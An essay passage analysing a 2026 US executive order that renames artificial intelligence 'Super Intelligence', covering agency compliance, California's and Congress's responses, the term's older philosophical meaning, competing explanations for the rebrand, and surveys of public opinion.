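In both countries the name changed after the policy did. The *Wired* report supports this, since the partners' agreement changed about three months before the name. Lutnick could have given the same instructions to an "AI Safety Institute", and its staff would have had to follow them.

The names probably mattered more to outsiders. An official who wanted to keep testing models could defend the work as "security" or "standards" to politicians who associated "safety" with censorship or delay. In December 2025 the international network of such institutes also replaced "safety" in its title with "measurement, evaluation and science".

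### From a complaint to an executive order

Trump disliked the word "artificial" more than a year before he tried to replace it. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces this dislike to the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the name and asked for a new one. "It's not artificial, it's genius," he said. That December he suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws. Neither remark visibly changed official language, and in June 2026 he signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

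On 19 September 2026, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. He ran more than one poll, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of them, according to *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). Three days after the first list appeared, he told the UN General Assembly that he had chosen "super" instead. He said all American documents would use the word, and he hoped the world's would too, because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He seemed unsure whether the name would spread, and told the delegates they would soon find out if he had any power.

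The State Department then told American diplomats to change every reference in their documents and positions. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another online vote that Trump held, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The executive order cites no other consultation. The voters were followers of Trump who chose to take part, so the result is a worse measure of national opinion than a random sample of 1,000 people would be. They also couldn't vote to keep "artificial intelligence", so the vote doesn't show that most people wanted a change, even among his followers.

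Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* quotes the order's requirement that agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". On the same day the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

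### Same systems, new initials

The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, which covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, if these influence "real or virtual environments". This includes chatbots that can write legal briefs, spam filters, and programs that predict which trains will run late. A federal agency's spam filter therefore went from being an example of artificial intelligence on 28 September to being an example of Super Intelligence two days later.

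The definition of "Super Intelligence" covers far more than the words suggest, while the definition of "bioengineered" on American food labels covers less than the word suggests. A legislature can legally define a term however it likes, but people who read only the term will be misled about what it covers.

According to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new federal definition and any changes to the old one. Only Congress can enact these proposals.

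Congress's response to such a proposal could matter more than the order. If Congress only replaced one term with the other throughout federal law, the same systems would remain covered. But if it defined Super Intelligence as only the most capable models and put that definition into existing statutes, those statutes would no longer cover the spam filter or the train program. Wiley Rein expects any proposal to affect laws on NIST's standards work and on federally funded research, so a narrower definition could change which projects get money, much as the official definition of nanotechnology did.

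The immediate burden falls on people who have to keep track of the rules. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns privacy and compliance staff that they will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. Suppose a company sells shift-scheduling software to a federal agency and to a hospital in California. The agency's next request for bids may use "SI", while the hospital's contract and the state laws that apply to it use "AI". A lawyer who searches the company's files for one term will miss documents that use only the other.

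### Who says "SI"?

Senior officials mostly adopted the term "SI", with varying enthusiasm. At a briefing on 13 November, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might have caused a failure that had halted flights across the country. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, though Hendrix thought he might almost have been joking. A week later, the Treasury secretary used "SI" for the military agreement with China. NIST announced that it was updating its communications, and the administration named a new body the Super Intelligence Task Force.

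On 8 October Trump posted that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", but his own White House was still using the phrase, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which drew on Axios reporting. The White House web page that carried the order had the menu entries "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

Two months later, Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Newsweek, 6 December 2026) that officials had mostly complied but several departments still used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, introduced it as the department's main effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of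 the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

Some of this probably isn't disobedience. Researchers name their own projects, and the order exempts older documents. Renaming MAESTRO would also make it harder for scientists to find the project's earlier papers. But a member of the public reading the announcement could reasonably wonder whether "Super Intelligence" and "AI" were two technologies.

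Companies had an incentive to please the president but little reason to change what they told customers. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. At the White House, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said "AI" once, corrected himself and promised to get good at using the new term. He had also begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Other executives at the event kept saying "AI", as Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*.

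Off the record, some company representatives told Lawler that they supported the change and would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies. Others didn't expect it to spread beyond those settings. One compared it to the Gulf of America, Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives adopted. That comparison suggests that people use "SI" depending on who is listening, much like the drone industry's technical names.

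### Sacramento and Congress refuse

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the order within a day. His own executive order of 30 September directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...", as quoted by Giella. The state's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described this as "declaring the obvious" and added that super intelligence was clearly not coming from the White House.

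Besides the joke, Newsom had a practical reason to keep the terminology consistent. On the same day, he signed several AI laws, including one that forbids employers to rely on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss someone. If a state agency enforced such a law while calling the technology something else, it would invite arguments about whether the two terms meant the same thing. But a federal executive order can't change the wording of state statutes, so the laws would have meant the same without Newsom's order.

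Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to reaching, what he called the high bar of super intelligence. He therefore objected to how broadly Trump used the term, but accepted its earlier meaning.

### A word that already had a meaning

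The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made its title the usual word for this idea. He defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest.

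A machine can be superhuman at many tasks and still not meet that definition. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and today's strongest models surpass expert humans at some much harder tasks. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to surpass them at almost everything, including tasks where current systems still make mistakes that a careful person would not. Companies were using the word to describe a goal before Trump took it up. The founders of Safe Superintelligence put it in their company's name in 2024, and Meta named a laboratory after it in 2025.

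Both meanings are now in use, sometimes within one company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used "super intelligence" for the company's technology on a call with investors in October. Giella quotes a recent warning by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The industry usually writes "superintelligence" and Trump writes "Super Intelligence", but the two sound the same when spoken.

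In the same week as Lieu's post, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, by which he meant systems far beyond human ability. The federal definition of Super Intelligence also covers spam filters, so a literal ban under that definition would remove them from government offices. No court would read a carefully drafted ban that way, because the bill would contain its own definition. The shared name could still confuse voters, who may read that the president promotes super intelligence and a senator wants to ban it, and conclude that the two men are talking about the same systems.

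### Three explanations for the new name

Trump's official reason is that the name no longer fits the technology. The order contrasts systems that "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" with today's frontier models, which it says help people do what was impossible before. This argument has some merit. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote about simulating intelligence, and an expert who uses a model to solve a problem that had gone unsolved for decades may find "simulation" a poor description of what happened.

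The argument supports a new name for the most capable models, but the order applies that name to every system covered by the old definition. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The claim that "artificial" means fake is also only half right, because the word can also describe something real, such as artificial light.

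A second explanation is political. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that opposition to AI and data centres would hold the industry back, and describes the label as part of an effort to change the story about AI. According to Walker, Trump took up the renaming amid protests over data centres, worries about jobs and new warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Walker also reports that advisers cautioned Trump that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. The political explanation fits the timing of the order better than the capability argument, since the models improved throughout the 14 months in which Trump complained but did nothing.

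Hendrix offers a third explanation, that the name reflects Trump's wish to project dominance. Trump has said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". The explanations are compatible, and Trump's irritation with the word "artificial" in July 2025 looks sincere, even if his advisers later hoped to gain something from it.

"Super" is an odd choice if the aim is to calm people. Trump told reporters on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". As Lawler points out, most Americans already agree that AI is not a hoax, which is why they worry about it. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence can now quote the federal government saying that the era of superintelligence has begun.

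Another critic, Litt (2026), argues in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that Trump removed the wrong word, because the public vocabulary already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and "far too little on artifice". On this view, "artificial" was the more useful word because it reminds people that somebody made the system and could have made it differently. Critics of anthropomorphic language would probably agree, although the experiments on such language have found little immediate effect on readers' opinions.

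### Polls on AI, on superintelligence and on the name

Americans were wary of AI under its old name. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. A few months later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop it until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should, and 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

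| Survey | What it asked about | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 5,023 US adults | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 2,000 US adults | 64% said not until proved safe, or never |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The better term for the technology | US respondents | 53% "artificial intelligence", 9% "super intelligence" |

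The 14-point gap between the 50 and 64 percent results does not measure the effect of the word "superhuman", because Pew asked about a feeling and the campaigners asked about a policy. Someone may enjoy using a chatbot and still want much more powerful systems to be delayed. The 64 percent also combines people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing with people who would never accept it. The two surveys described different machines as well, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the description. The institute published its result alongside a public call for a prohibition, which is a reason to examine the wording closely but not to dismiss the answers.

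The YouGov survey, which Lawler cites, is the only one of the three about the new name. It asked people in the week of the order which of the two terms was better. Like the Melbourne survey of drone names, it measures which name people prefer, not whether they would accept the technology. Familiarity also favours a name that people have heard for years. Counts of online searches would be even weaker evidence, because a surge in searches for "super intelligence" would show only that people had come across the phrase, and some of them would be looking for jokes about it.

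No published wording experiment seems to have compared "AI" with "super intelligence". Existing research gives reasons to expect opposite results. People may read "super intelligence" as "AI", as they may have read "unmanned aerial system" as "drone", and give the same answers they would have given about "AI". Or they may take the name as a claim about what the machine can do, as many drivers seem to have done with "Autopilot". The name could then make the technology seem both more impressive and more frightening, and average opinion might hardly change.

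A good test would pair each name with two descriptions, one of an ordinary program that sorts benefit claims and one of a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. If the name changed opinions of the first much more than of the second, readers were probably using "super" to guess abilities that the description left out.

Even in a large experiment, Democrats and Republicans who read "Super Intelligence" may now be reacting to Trump, who has made the phrase his own and called people who refuse it the enemy. The drone researchers did not have this problem. Researchers could compare the parties' answers or tell some participants that a company had chosen the name, but they can't make people forget where they heard it. They could have tested the two words with far less interference before the UN speech.
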